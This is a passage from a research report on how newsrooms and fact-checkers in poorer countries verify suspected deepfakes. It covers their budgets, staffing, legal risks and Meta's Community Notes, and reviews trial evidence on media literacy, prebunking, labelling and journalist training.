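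| A SynthID check found a watermark | "An AI tool made or altered at least part of the recording." |
| Detectors and experts disagree | "We could not establish whether AI was used." |

The headline should state the best-supported finding. If the voice later turns out to be a mimic's, "Candidate has not withdrawn" will still be accurate, but "AI fake of candidate" will need a correction.

Words such as "probably" need a fixed meaning inside the newsroom. An editor might keep "very probably" for findings that would be right at least nine times in ten, the standard the odds formula for detector flags was meant to meet. Little research has tested how readers of fact-checks understand such phrases, particularly in smaller languages. Some languages don't separate "possibly" from "probably" as English does, so it helps to read the draft to a few people outside the newsroom and ask them what they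 understood.

The article should show its evidence: an archived copy of the item, who examined it and when, which tools they used, which known recordings they compared, and any result that contradicted the conclusion. Fact-checkers increasingly ask the Force for this. They wanted a detailed analysis of a video of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, to educate their readers, even though the signs of manipulation were obvious. Anlen and Wojciak advise developers to avoid the labels "real" and "fake", since AI-made material need not be deceptive. Reporters can call a claim "false" once they have disproved it, but using the same word for the recording as well causes problems.

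Sometimes a newsroom should publish nothing. If a clip has reached only a few private groups, an article about it may bring it a much larger audience. If the experts are undecided and nobody can confirm or refute the claim itself, a story saying so mostly repeats the claim. The analysts who received the walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's war reported low confidence, and anlen judges that giving no answer was better than giving a bad one. An inconclusive result is worth reporting when the clip has already spread widely, or when a politician or rival outlet has claimed more certainty than the evidence supports.

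### Does relying on outside experts hold newsrooms back?

One objection to sending the hardest cases abroad is that the answer may come too late and the skill stays with the people who already have it. The delay is real, although nobody has published figures for it. In GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, Yurkova warns that analysis takes time even for someone with voice samples and the training to use them. A newsroom can make up for much of that delay by publishing what it knows about the claim while it waits.

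Vicente's team found that real cases expose weaknesses in its tools that public datasets do not, so the laboratory that receives hard cases is the one that improves, rather than the newsroom that sends them. The analysis also suffers when specialists don't know the language or the local context. Wojciak and anlen report that such experts had to rely on the tools' output alone and could not spot its errors.

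Forensic teams are scarce. They need people who can retrain detectors whenever a new generator appears. *Expression of interest*, WITNESS's form for joining the Force, says the Force's growth depends on resources and partners' capacity. Even Recod.ai, in a large country with strong universities, saw only 20 videos in a year. A separate laboratory in every small country would see too few cases to keep its staff in practice.

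Sharing such teams within a region is a reasonable compromise, and WITNESS has begun to try it. In September 2026, ahead of the October election in Brazil, it launched its first regional Force there with Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts (WITNESS, *News and Events*). Brazil was the easy place to start because it already had both. A similar team for West Africa or mainland South-East Asia would probably have to start with training and with detectors tested on the region's languages.

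Outside help can also come from countries that aren't rich. The Georgian fact-checkers got part of their analysis from India, and a Brazilian laboratory checked the video from Haifa for a French agency. A newsroom still has to listen to the dialect, know who was in the room, and keep reference recordings itself. If a radio station saves half an hour of clean speech from every candidate before the campaign begins, any forensic team, local or foreign, can compare later voice notes with it.

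## What newsrooms in poorer countries have to work with

Tracing a voice note, testing a detector on local clips and saving recordings of every candidate all take staff, money and officials who respond to calls. Several organisations have tried to measure what newsrooms have available. They know more about dedicated fact-checkers than about ordinary newsrooms, and the largest survey of budgets doesn't report rich and poor countries separately.

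### Counting the fact-checkers

The Reporters' Lab at Duke University keeps a worldwide database of fact-checking projects, from independent organisations to desks inside newspapers. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages. That leaves about 80 countries without any. The total peaked at 464 in 2024. In 2025, 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing.

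Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas each lost a handful of projects, but Africa had far fewer to begin with. According to *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025), Africa had 66 or 67 projects between 2022 and 2024, while Europe had 139 by 2024. That is roughly one project for every 22 million Africans and one for every 5 million Europeans.

These totals are approximate. In June 2025 the lab put the number of projects at the end of 2024 at 451, and a year later it had raised the figure to 464 after finding some it had missed. That correction of 13 is more than half the net loss of 23 in 2025, so part of the loss may disappear in a later count. The lab probably tends to find small projects that publish in local languages late.

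Counting projects per person can also mislead. India has about two dozen projects for more than 1.4 billion people, or one for every 60 million, while Cambodia had one in 2025 for fewer than 18 million. But Indian fact-checkers can divide the languages among them and send difficult clips to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, and BOOM alone published over a thousand fact-checks in 2025. Cambodia's project has no other local project to share the work with, and it works in Khmer, which some of the forensic tools available to WITNESS could not process.

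Fact-checks are available in 70 languages, about 1% of the roughly 7,000 that people speak. The share of people without fact-checks in a language they understand is much smaller than 99%, because the 70 include most of the largest languages and many people speak more than one. That share is still large in countries such as Nigeria, which has more than 500 languages. Dubawa, a fact-checker there, publishes in English and three others.

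### Staff and budgets

The best figures on what a fact-checking organisation has to spend come from the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). The network, which is part of the Poynter Institute in the United States, has a code of principles that fact-checkers can sign if they meet its standards. In February 2026 it surveyed all its signatories, and 141 organisations in 71 countries replied, or 77.5% of the total. They reported these budgets for 2025:

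| Budget | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Up to $20,000 | 14.2% |
| $20,001–$100,000 | 22.7% |
| $100,001–$500,000 | 37.6% |
| $500,001–$999,999 | 8.5% |
| $1 million or more | 17.0% |

More than a third of the organisations had $100,000 or less for the whole year. An organisation in the lowest band has to pay its staff, transport and phone bills out of $20,000, so a subscription to a commercial detector would leave less money for wages.

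Over a third of the organisations (35.5%) had one to five full-time employees, and another 26.2% had six to ten. In a team of five, properly testing a detector on a few hundred local clips could occupy one person for a week or more, which the team could not spare during an election. The share of organisations that cut staff rose from 14.9% in 2024 to 38.3% in 2025, while the share that added staff fell from 42.6% to 23.4%.

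The share of organisations with ten or fewer employees fell in the same year, from 73.7% to 61.7%, even though staff cuts should have pushed it up. The most likely explanation is that a different set of organisations answered, perhaps because some of the smallest had closed or left the network. Because the survey leaves out organisations that had closed by February 2026, it makes the field look healthier than it is.

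Even among these, only 22.6% called their finances sustainable. Another 67.2% said they were vulnerable, for example because they depended on one funder, and 8.8% were in crisis, which could mean trouble paying wages or closure within six months.

### Tools, training and AI policies

In 2025, 53.3% of the network's respondents had built AI tools into their work, and another 27.7% had tried them. Respondents mostly used the tools for research and translation. The obstacles they named included high costs (48.9%), a lack of reliable tools (44.5%), poor support for languages other than English (36.5%), and a lack of technical expertise (35%). These answers concern AI tools in general, and the network published no figure for how many organisations pay for a detector.

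The share of organisations listing access to technology among their three biggest challenges fell from 44.3% in 2024 to 30.7% in 2025. The International Fact-Checking Network warns that money troubles may have pushed technology off some lists, since respondents could choose only three challenges and 89.1% chose funding. Half of the respondents also called deepfakes a major challenge.

The main source on ordinary newsrooms is a survey that the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity that trains journalists, ran in late 2024. *Journalism in the AI era* (Radcliffe, 2025) reports the results. According to the Reuters Institute, 221 journalists in more than 76 countries and territories of the Global South replied. About 80% of them said their newsroom had no AI policy. CNTI (2026), a research centre for news and technology, judges that this figure has almost certainly changed since.

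Fact-checkers have moved faster. The share of the network's respondents with formal guidelines for using AI was 32% in 2024 and 50.4% in 2025. The two surveys can't be compared closely, because one asked organisations and the other asked individuals, several of whom may work for the same employer. A written policy may also be of little help in choosing a detector, as CNTI found that newsroom policies tend to set out principles and rarely cover how to buy tools. They may not specify who should test a detector or whether a source's voice note can be sent to its supplier.

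The Foundation's survey can't show how common training is among journalists because, as Radcliffe explains, everyone in it had taken the Foundation's own courses. Journalists who get a place on an international course probably work for better-connected newsrooms than those who don't, so the true share of newsrooms without an AI policy in 2024 may have been higher than 80%.

CNTI ran another survey in the last months of 2024, with 433 journalists in 63 countries. It points out that nobody has a global census of journalists, so there is no way to check whether any such sample is typical. Each of the counts leaves out different people:

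| Source | Who it covers | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan | 437 projects that publish fact-checks | Newsrooms that verify material without publishing fact-checks, and projects the lab hasn't found |
| International Fact-Checking Network | 141 signatories of its code | Organisations that never signed, didn't reply or have closed |
| Radcliffe | 221 alumni of one foundation's training | Journalists who never attended its courses |
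| CNTI | 433 journalists, reached largely through professional associations and mailing lists | Journalists outside those circles |

Some freelancers could answer CNTI's survey because two freelancers' associations passed it on to their members, but small local radio stations barely appear in any of the four surveys. This is a serious gap because these stations may be the only outlets that reach the people who heard a fake. D+C's *Six key takeaways from the Africa Facts Summit 2026* (2026) reports that news in Goma, in eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, travels mainly through WhatsApp groups and markets, and that many Africans still get all their news from radio and other traditional media. A station in such a place may air listeners' clips every day, but the surveys would not show whether anyone there knows how to check them.

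### Where the money comes from

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, pays outside fact-checkers to rate posts on its platforms. In January 2025 it announced the end of this programme in the United States but kept it running elsewhere. Nearly 160 of the projects in the Duke count, about a third, were taking part at the time. Among the network's respondents, 56.2% took part in 2025, and 85 organisations said how much of their income came from it:

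| Share of 2025 income from Meta | Organisations |
|---|---|
| 1–9% | 3.5% |
| 10–25% | 17.6% |
| 26–50% | 29.4% |
| 51–75% | 16.5% |
| 76–100% | 21.2% |
| Not sure | 11.8% |

If each band is counted at its midpoint, Meta provided on average about half the income of those who knew the figure. The International Fact-Checking Network gives a lower average of 34.3%, down from 45.5% in 2024, and lists grants as the largest source at 46.2%. But its averages for all income sources add up to 128%, so they can't all describe the same group of organisations. The bands are therefore a safer guide to how much a Meta partner depends on its funding.

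TikTok's programme, a much smaller source, fell from 11.9% to 5.1% by the same measure. Logically Facts, a fact-checker based in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after it lost its income from both companies. Many others could also have to stop if they lost one contract, because 56.9% of the network's respondents got at least half their income from a single source.

The other shock of 2025 was the end of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had funded news media in many poorer countries. The network says that media spending fell worldwide as a result, especially in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe. Neither the network nor Ryan counted the closures or job losses that followed. Nor can anyone work them out from the 45.3% of fact-checking organisations that reported lower revenue in 2025, because that figure includes organisations in rich countries and those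 that lost money from platforms.

The Duke census gives a rough upper limit on the damage to dedicated fact-checkers. Only a little over 30 projects in its database closed in 2025 for any reason, and some of those were American. The database doesn't cover ordinary newsrooms, so it wouldn't include a community radio station that went off air after losing its US grant.

### Meta's plans for Latin America

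On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes as a replacement for paid fact-checkers in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, including Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras and Venezuela. Volunteers write corrections to posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Meta hopes the notes will end the need for the fact-checking programme but has given no date, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

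Loupia (2026) reports in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* that the public can't see the notes during the test and that Meta's paid fact-checking programme continues. LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, asked Meta not to replace the programme with the notes. So did Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions. The board argued that the notes often rely on professional fact-checks, so removing the fact-checkers would weaken the notes too.

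Meta's case for Community Notes rests on figures from the United States. After a year and a half, the program had more than 1.4 million contributors there, who had produced more than 50,000 published notes. More than 200 million people saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor. Most members of any volunteer project do little, so that ratio alone doesn't show that the system is failing, but volunteers who never see their notes published may give up.

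Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 had a Community Note. The share on X, which has run a similar system for longer, was 20.5%. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old US fact-checking programme. Both can be true if volunteers correct many posts that professional fact-checkers would never have picked, but miss most of the posts that professionals would have picked.

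These results come from one news agency's work in one country, so they are a weak guide to Bolivia or Guatemala. There is reason to expect worse results in smaller languages, because a note needs several people with different views who can read the post, and there may be too few contributors who read Quechua or K'iche'. Notes appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so they don't appear on a clip shared in a private WhatsApp group. A fact-checker paid partly by Meta can spend some of the week answering a tipline, and that work may end if the programme does.

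### What fact-checkers dare to check

Money and staff are of limited use where checking politicians' claims is dangerous. allAfrica's *What Gets Fact-Checked?* (2026) describes a study by the media scholars Chikezie Uzuegbunam, Chinedu Ononiwu and Masaki Magack, who interviewed 19 experienced fact-checkers between January and August 2025. Five worked in each of Cameroon, Kenya and Nigeria, and four in South Africa. The researchers chose these countries to cover a range of political systems, from authoritarian Cameroon to South Africa, where the constitution protects the press.

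The Cameroonian fact-checkers said they mostly avoided politics out of fear, and one called checking the authorities "a risky enterprise". Instead, they checked claims about fires, road accidents, armed robberies and the deaths of public figures, and rumours about footballers and musicians. A fact-checker in Cameroon who received the voice note about the withdrawing candidate might well decide not to check it, however good the tools were.

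The Kenyans described a much wider job that included settling public disputes and holding leaders to account. One organisation has set up channels for the public to send in viral photos, and large newsrooms bring in specialists to teach reporters how to trace pictures and videos to their source. The Kenyans too reported harassment, as well as organised disinformation from both the government's side and the opposition's. In Nigeria, newer fact-checkers and those inside newsrooms saw checking as one task within journalism, while senior ones also wanted to teach the public and follow how false stories spread over time.

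The study included four or five people per country, so it can't show how common these views are, and the researchers say they did not set out to measure that. The contrast between Cameroon and Kenya is still hard to attribute to chance, because the Cameroonians themselves cited a danger as their reason.

Access to information also varies. Officials in Cameroon rarely cooperate with fact-checkers, and eyewitnesses are often too afraid to talk. In Kenya, politicians and officials often don't answer fact-checkers' questions about viral claims, sometimes because they see the media as hostile. Worldwide, 19% of the network's respondents listed access to reliable data or sources among their three biggest challenges.

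The checks a newsroom can use depend partly on whether officials respond. If nobody at the election office answers the phone, the newsroom loses its quickest way to confirm whether a candidate is withdrawing and has to rely more on detectors and outside experts. Unhelpful officials can therefore hinder verification more than the lack of a software licence.

### Law and platforms in South Asia

Three workshops in South Asia show how differently the same problem plays out in neighbouring countries. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the Global South*, brought together 49 people online in 2025, including journalists, fact-checkers, lawyers and activists. In sessions of about three hours, participants judged real and AI-made clips, described cases they had dealt with, worked through an invented crisis, and designed and voted on remedies. The table sets out what they reported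 and how they coped:

| | Sri Lanka | India | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Law | No law specific to deepfakes | No specific law; participants found the general IT law slow and hard to use | No specific law |
| Platforms | Often ignored or rejected takedown requests | Sent automated rejections despite forensic evidence | Offered no contact for complaints |
| Detection tools | Poorly adapted to Sinhala | Not adapted to local languages, or not open to enough people | Participants asked for models trained on Bengali |
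| Where people turn | Journalists' networks and personal contacts at platforms | Other fact-checkers and the Deepfakes Analysis Unit | Feminist groups that support victims |

In Sri Lanka, a technologist showed that manipulated political content in Sinhala had stayed online for weeks despite several reports, while similar content in English came down within hours. One person's examples can't establish how often platforms treat the two languages differently, but participants in the other countries told similar stories. An Indian fact-checker said it was practically impossible to respond to synthetic content in Hindi, Marathi and Tamil at the same time with detectors trained mainly on English. A lawyer in Bangladesh could not start a removal request because there was nobody at the platforms to send it to.

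When platforms give newsrooms poor support, a correct verdict may have little effect, as with the Indian fact-checker whose forensic report was automatically rejected. India still has much more to work with than its neighbours. Its fact-checkers share information about suspicious items as they appear, and several of those at the workshop were already working with the Deepfakes Analysis Unit. Participants considered even these arrangements fragile and out of reach for rural people.

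Legal reform came first in the voting in all three countries, but new laws can put journalists at risk. Gamage and colleagues cite criticism that the authorities in Bangladesh used the Digital Security Act of 2018, since replaced, against journalists and activists. A broadly worded ban on deepfakes could be used the same way, for example if a minister calls a genuine recording synthetic and has the reporter who published it charged.

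The participants came mostly from cities and had good internet connections. The researchers found them through the networks of a University of Colombo laboratory and then through professional referrals. Rural reporters, older people and those who read little are represented only by what others said about them. Their situation is probably worse than the one participants described in the workshops.

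### Lawsuits, threats and exile

Among the International Fact-Checking Network's respondents, 20.4% faced legal action over their journalism in 2025, compared with 16.4% the year before. The increase is about five organisations, too few to call a trend. Respondents also reported pressure or interference from government authorities (29.2%) and harassment or threats (65%, down from 78%). Over half offered legal help to harassed staff, but 44.5% had no formal harassment policy.

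A lawsuit takes up a much larger share of a small organisation's budget than a large one's. An organisation with an annual budget of $20,000 could spend all of it on a lawyer and still lose, so even a weak case may persuade it to drop a story. The survey doesn't record stories dropped for this reason, so its count of lawsuits probably understates the law's effect.

More than 80 of the projects in the Duke count work in countries that Reporters Without Borders judges particularly dangerous for journalism. India, which has many fact-checkers, is one of these countries. Rosie Pioth, the founder of Fact-Check Congo, had to leave the Republic of the Congo after receiving threats over her reporting on the 1982 bombing of Brazzaville's airport. She told El País that she was safe but facing serious material and administrative hardship. In a country with few fact-checkers, losing one can remove much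 of the national capacity.

New projects still appear in difficult places. Thibitisha Fact began publishing in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in early 2025, and The ClarityDesk started in South Sudan that June.

Opponents can also use a fact-checker's funding against it. In October 2026 several Albanian media outlets circulated articles questioning the independence of Faktoje, a fact-checking organisation that was still working with Meta at the time. The articles drew on financial statements that Faktoje publishes voluntarily, according to *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026), a statement from EFCSN, the European fact-checking network Faktoje belongs to. Faktoje believes the attacks were a response to its fact-checks about protests in the country. The International Fact-Checking Network's code requires every signatory to disclose its sources of funding, so any of them could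 face the same tactic, and those that depend mainly on foreign grants or Meta's money are the easiest targets.

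## Which interventions have evidence behind them

Funders can help these newsrooms by paying for training, software, expert help, local recordings or wages, or they can fund programmes for the public, such as classes on judging news. Researchers have tested these options very unevenly. Editors would most like to know whether an intervention raises the share of verdicts a newsroom gets right or cuts the hours it needs to reach them, but researchers have more often measured what the audience believed afterwards. Many programmes report only their activity, such as workshop attendance, which can be high even if the workshop has no effect.

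Most trials give their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If a course has an effect of 0.3 SD, the average person who took it scores higher than about 62% of those who didn't. With an effect of 0.06 SD, the figure is about 52%, barely above the 50% expected if the course had no effect.

### Sending people fact-checks

In 2020 the researchers Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in online surveys in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw a false claim, some saw the claim followed by the fact-check, and a control group saw neither. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, with little difference between countries. Most of the effects were still measurable more than two weeks later. Corrections seem to work about as well in Nigeria as in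 Britain when people read them, but the survey ensured that participants did.

J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa* summarises a trial run in more everyday conditions. For six months, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent participants three fact-checks every two weeks, either as one-sentence texts with links or as podcasts of four to eight minutes. The researchers recruited English-speaking adults through Facebook, about three quarters of whom lived in urban areas. Most recipients also got monthly quizzes on the fact-checks and earned more for correct answers. A control group received no fact-checks and got quizzes on popular culture.

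At the end, 4,543 people judged two true and two false stories that Africa Check had not covered. Those who had received fact-checks and the matching quizzes were 0.06 SD better than the control group at telling true from false. They were also 0.11 SD more sceptical of well-known conspiracy theories. Without the paid quizzes, the fact-checks made little difference. Even with the quizzes, people did not change where they got their news or how often they tried to verify it.

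The one-sentence texts worked at least as well as the podcasts. This is useful for a small newsroom because a sentence costs almost nothing to produce once the fact-check is done. Recipients opened only about 11% of the links, so the verdict has to be in the message itself.

In *Do WhatsApp news channels help users navigate the information environment?* (2026), Mont'Alverne, Rossini and Kalogeropoulos asked 601 people in Brazil in late 2024 to subscribe to a regional news channel or a fact-checking channel run by the media group Globo. Belief in misinformation did not change, though people felt less tired of news. The trial was too small to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, so it doesn't contradict the South African trial. Both suggest that newsrooms shouldn't expect a WhatsApp channel to make followers much better at judging other stories.

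### Why the Indian trials disagree

Three Indian trials of media literacy appear to contradict each other. In the earliest, published by Andrew Guess and colleagues in 2020, participants spent a few minutes reading six tips for spotting false news. The tips improved the judgement of urban, English-speaking internet users by 0.11 SD, but had no effect when staff delivered them face to face to people who were mostly offline.

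Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested a longer lesson in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, during the 2019 election. About two thirds of the 1,224 participants received an hour of training at home, including two ways of verifying information, and the rest were a control group. On average, the training did not improve participants' ability to identify false stories, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying those that suited their party.

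In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) returned to Bihar to test a much longer course. They enrolled 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages and randomly assigned half of the villages to four 90-minute classes on health misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework. The other villages got the same number of classes in conversational English. A state agency offered both as official courses with a certificate. The classes took place in community libraries and needed no internet, which mattered because only 11.5% of the students owned a mobile phone. About 43% of the students came from Hindi-speaking homes, 30% from Bhojpuri-speaking ones and 9% from Magahi-speaking ones.

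After the misinformation course, students were 0.32 SD better at telling true health stories from false ones, and six of the eight test stories had not come up in class. When the researchers telephoned 2,059 students four months later, the effect was still 0.26 SD. The effect on political stories, which the course had not covered, was 0.31 SD. The students' parents had improved too.

The trials differed in several ways, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered. Amar and colleagues stress the amount of teaching, which is plausible because six hours with homework gives people time to practise. The students were also younger than Badrinathan's participants, and they learned from health examples in an official class rather than from a visitor during an election campaign. The two groups of villages also had different teachers, so some of the effect may come from who taught the course.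 A trial that assigned villages to one, two or four sessions of the same course would show how much the length matters.

Some earlier media literacy trials in the Global South did find effects, although Amar and colleagues write that none did. Their own footnotes report the 0.11 SD gain from the Indian tips and a gain of 0.12–0.15 SD from a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire. Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine trials in the Global South in *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* and judged some of them effective. They recommend short, cheap lessons just before elections because these lessons can reach many people. That is sensible advice for an election two weeks away, though the effects of the tips faded within weeks.

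A classroom course takes far more effort. The Bihar team needed 50 teachers and roughly 1,700 hours of classes to reach about 6,800 students. No newsroom could do that alone. Stanford Social Innovation Review notes that a government that benefits from false stories may not want to run such a course, and that adults who have left school are hard to reach. Badrinathan's next project compares two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools.

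### Prebunking

Prebunking means warning people about a false story or a manipulation technique before they meet it, so that they recognise it later. It would suit a newsroom that expects a fake withdrawal note on the eve of an election, since the newsroom could warn listeners about such notes a week earlier.

Researchers have had mixed results with warning people about false stories. A 2023 trial in India that adapted the method for people offline found no effect, according to Amar and colleagues. In Brazil, researchers working with the newspaper Folha de São Paulo during the 2020 local elections found that warnings made participants more sceptical of false stories. But in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview published by the research network EGAP, they said they had repeated the study partly because of problems in carrying out the first one. They also noticed that people who received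 no warning believed false stories more after seeing them a second time. A warning that repeats a rumour in detail could therefore help spread it, so it's safer to describe the type of fake than to play an example.

### Teaching people to spot deepfakes

Most of the trials on deepfakes since 2025 took place in rich countries. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five short lessons among 1,200 Americans. The best raised accuracy on pictures by up to 13 percentage points without making people distrust real ones. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, also found that Americans got better at detecting deepfakes after learning specific techniques.

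Such lessons go out of date because they teach people to look for flaws that newer generators no longer leave. Video is also harder to judge. *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,361 people in Switzerland, who struggled to identify good deepfakes from the visual details of ten-second clips.

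The closest thing to a trial on voice notes comes from Pakistan. Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences played true and false news stories in the cloned voices of public figures to people with low digital literacy, varying both the story and the speaker. They then tested a lesson passed on by influential members of each community. *Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan* (2026) describes this design but gives no effect sizes. If the lesson worked, it would be more relevant to a radio station broadcasting in Hausa or Sindhi than any of the picture studies, because it doesn't require people to read.

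An earlier Pakistani trial by Ayesha Ali and Ihsan Qazi suggests that such a lesson should include personal feedback. A three-minute video about false news had no average effect on its own, but when staff added feedback on each participant's mistakes, people got better at identifying false stories by 0.14 standard deviations.

### Labels and tiplines

Labelling an item as AI-generated may make readers doubt its accuracy as well as change their beliefs about how it was produced. In experiments by Altay and Gilardi with American and British participants, listed in Pfänder and Altay's (2025) review, participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that no human had been involved. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. If a candidate approves a cloned-voice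 message about a real rally, a label saying only that AI made it could make voters doubt that the rally is real.

Warning labels may not reduce the sharing of false posts. In a 2021 experiment with about 15,000 Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria, warning flags had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share false posts about COVID-19. A prompt to think about accuracy reduced stated intentions to share them by about 5%. Stated intentions are a weaker measure than actual sharing.

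Published evidence on tiplines, including the one run by India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, consists mostly of activity counts. A study of a WhatsApp tipline during India's 2019 election also found that the tips included much of the most widely shared material in public groups. Tiplines can therefore show a newsroom what is circulating in private chats, which few other methods can do. This evidence does not establish whether the people who write in end up better informed.

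The nearest thing to a trial of a tipline is *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), an online experiment with 527 people in Singapore. Participants judged 16 news items shown with verdicts attributed to the government, news outlets or AI, and the experiment measured how accurate their judgements were and how far they followed the verdicts. They had not sent in the items themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a verdict on a worrying voice note they had forwarded to a tipline.

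A tipline could test this cheaply. Meedan, which makes tipline software, describes a function that automatically sends an existing fact-check to anyone who submits a similar item. An organisation using it could randomly assign each person a short text or a voice message in their own language, then ask a day later what they believe and whether they passed the correction on.

### Can volunteers' notes replace paid fact-checkers?

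One argument for Meta's Community Notes is that volunteers cost little and far outnumber professional fact-checkers. The notes may also persuade readers who distrust fact-checkers, because people with opposing views must approve each one.

Meta's Oversight Board doubts that this is enough. According to the opinion article *Real-Time Verification Is the Only Way to Stop Viral Lies* (Levine, 2026), the Board objects that notes often arrive late, reach too few people and are open to manipulation, and that these weaknesses matter most in a crisis. Meta has answered its critics by saying that it now labels more posts than before.

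Neither side's figures are conclusive, because they count notes and labels instead of measuring what people believe or share. But few of the posts that AFP's US bureau checked also had a note, so without the fact-checkers most of the posts they check would probably go unchecked. For election rumours, delay is probably the biggest weakness of notes, since a note that appears after the polls close is too late to inform voters.

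Meta is well placed to run a proper test in Latin America. It could attach a random half of the approved notes to posts, hide the rest, and compare how far the posts spread. It could do the same with the verdicts of its paid fact-checkers, separately for Spanish and Indigenous languages. The results would show how much each system reduces sharing and how quickly.

### Training journalists

Two experiments show that short training can improve professionals' accuracy, but neither took place in a poorer country. One tested a short video on reading scientific studies with 260 journalists in Germany. Those who watched it wrote correct headlines for 64% of the stories, compared with 36% for the others. The training covered science reporting, not media verification.

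Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested training on AI-made pictures with 32 US intelligence analysts. An expert gave them a 30-minute online talk with 50 AI-made and seven real pictures, pointing out flaws such as odd hands, impossible shadows and garbled text. The analysts judged one set of 40 pictures before the talk and another set of 40 after it. Half of them saw the sets in the opposite order, in case one set was easier.

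Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4 points. Most of the gain was on genuine pictures, where accuracy rose by 14 points. That is more useful to a newsroom, where most items are genuine. If 950 of 1,000 pictures were genuine, a 14-point gain would mean about 135 fewer of them were wrongly judged fake. Earlier training had tended to do the opposite. In one experiment that Kamali and colleagues cite, lessons improved accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by 5.

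The result is promising but uncertain. No control group judged both sets without hearing the talk, so practice may account for some of the gain. The analysts took the test immediately after the talk, and the pictures were clean files from generators available in 2024. A forwarded picture that had lost fine detail to compression would give them less to look at.

The most relevant trial took place in Bolivia. In 2020 Internews, an organisation that supports local media, randomly chose 73 of 145 eligible journalists and invited them to three two-hour online workshops on verification, taught with the Spanish fact-checking site Maldita.es. The journalists learned reverse image search, geolocation and metadata checks. They could then apply for about $200 to produce a story on misinformation, and they received daily lists of viral stories and weekly lists of popular fact-checks.

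*Can journalists be empowered through training and resources to counter misinformation?* (2022), a trial registry entry, reports that 63 of the 73 people invited attended at least one workshop and that the programme produced 44 stories. To measure its effects, the researchers surveyed both trial groups about a year later and collected everything the journalists published online. They do not seem to have published the results, so the programme's only public figures are activity counts.

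Even with results, the trial could have detected only a large effect. With 73 journalists in one group and 72 in the other, the smallest difference that a trial would find four times out of five is about:

2.8 × √(1/73 + 1/72) ≈ 0.47 SD

Using the journalists' answers from before the training would lower this effect a little, but it is still 1.5 times the effect of the four-month school course in Bihar. The researchers also registered their analysis plan in July 2022, more than a year after they finished collecting the survey data, which gives less protection against picking the most flattering outcomes.

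R4D (2023) reviewed a related Internews programme that trained Indigenous journalists and community radio staff in Bolivia to identify false information. Newsroom surveys leave these groups out. The review relied on interviews, which can show that participants valued the training but not whether fewer false claims went on air. In Nigeria, a study of trained journalists published by Dubawa recommended that trainers follow up on how the journalists use their new skills.

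Reporters who know how to check a claim may still not do it. During the 2014 US election campaign, Graves, Nyhan and Reifler sent randomly chosen reporters messages encouraging fact-checking. Messages about its professional standing increased fact-checking coverage, while messages about audience demand had less effect. An editor's praise for careful checks may therefore help a workshop succeed.

### Detectors, experts, local data and money

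For the other forms of support, the measurements mostly cover the tools or services themselves, so any effect on a newsroom's verdicts has to be inferred.

Paid detectors are usually more accurate than free ones, but a newsroom that has one may not use it, may misread its scores, or may trust a high-confidence wrong result in a language the tool doesn't cover. Better access could make verdicts worse if reporters stop tracing where an item came from once they have a score. Testing whether access improves verification would require comparing newsrooms, or verdicts, with and without the tool.

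**Expert desks** such as the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force publish case reports and a few totals. These show that specialists solved problems the newsroom could not, as with the genuine speech in Ghana. They don't show how many of the specialists' findings were right or how much faster newsrooms published with their help. Comparing a newsroom's results before and after it called in experts would be misleading, because newsrooms call them in when cases are getting harder.

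**Local speech and text data** has the best technical evidence behind it. It greatly improved text detection in Kazakh and speech recognition in Nigerian Pidgin, but these gains were measured in the software's error rates. A newsroom would benefit only if somebody turned the improved model into a tool, kept it up to date and set its threshold using local items.

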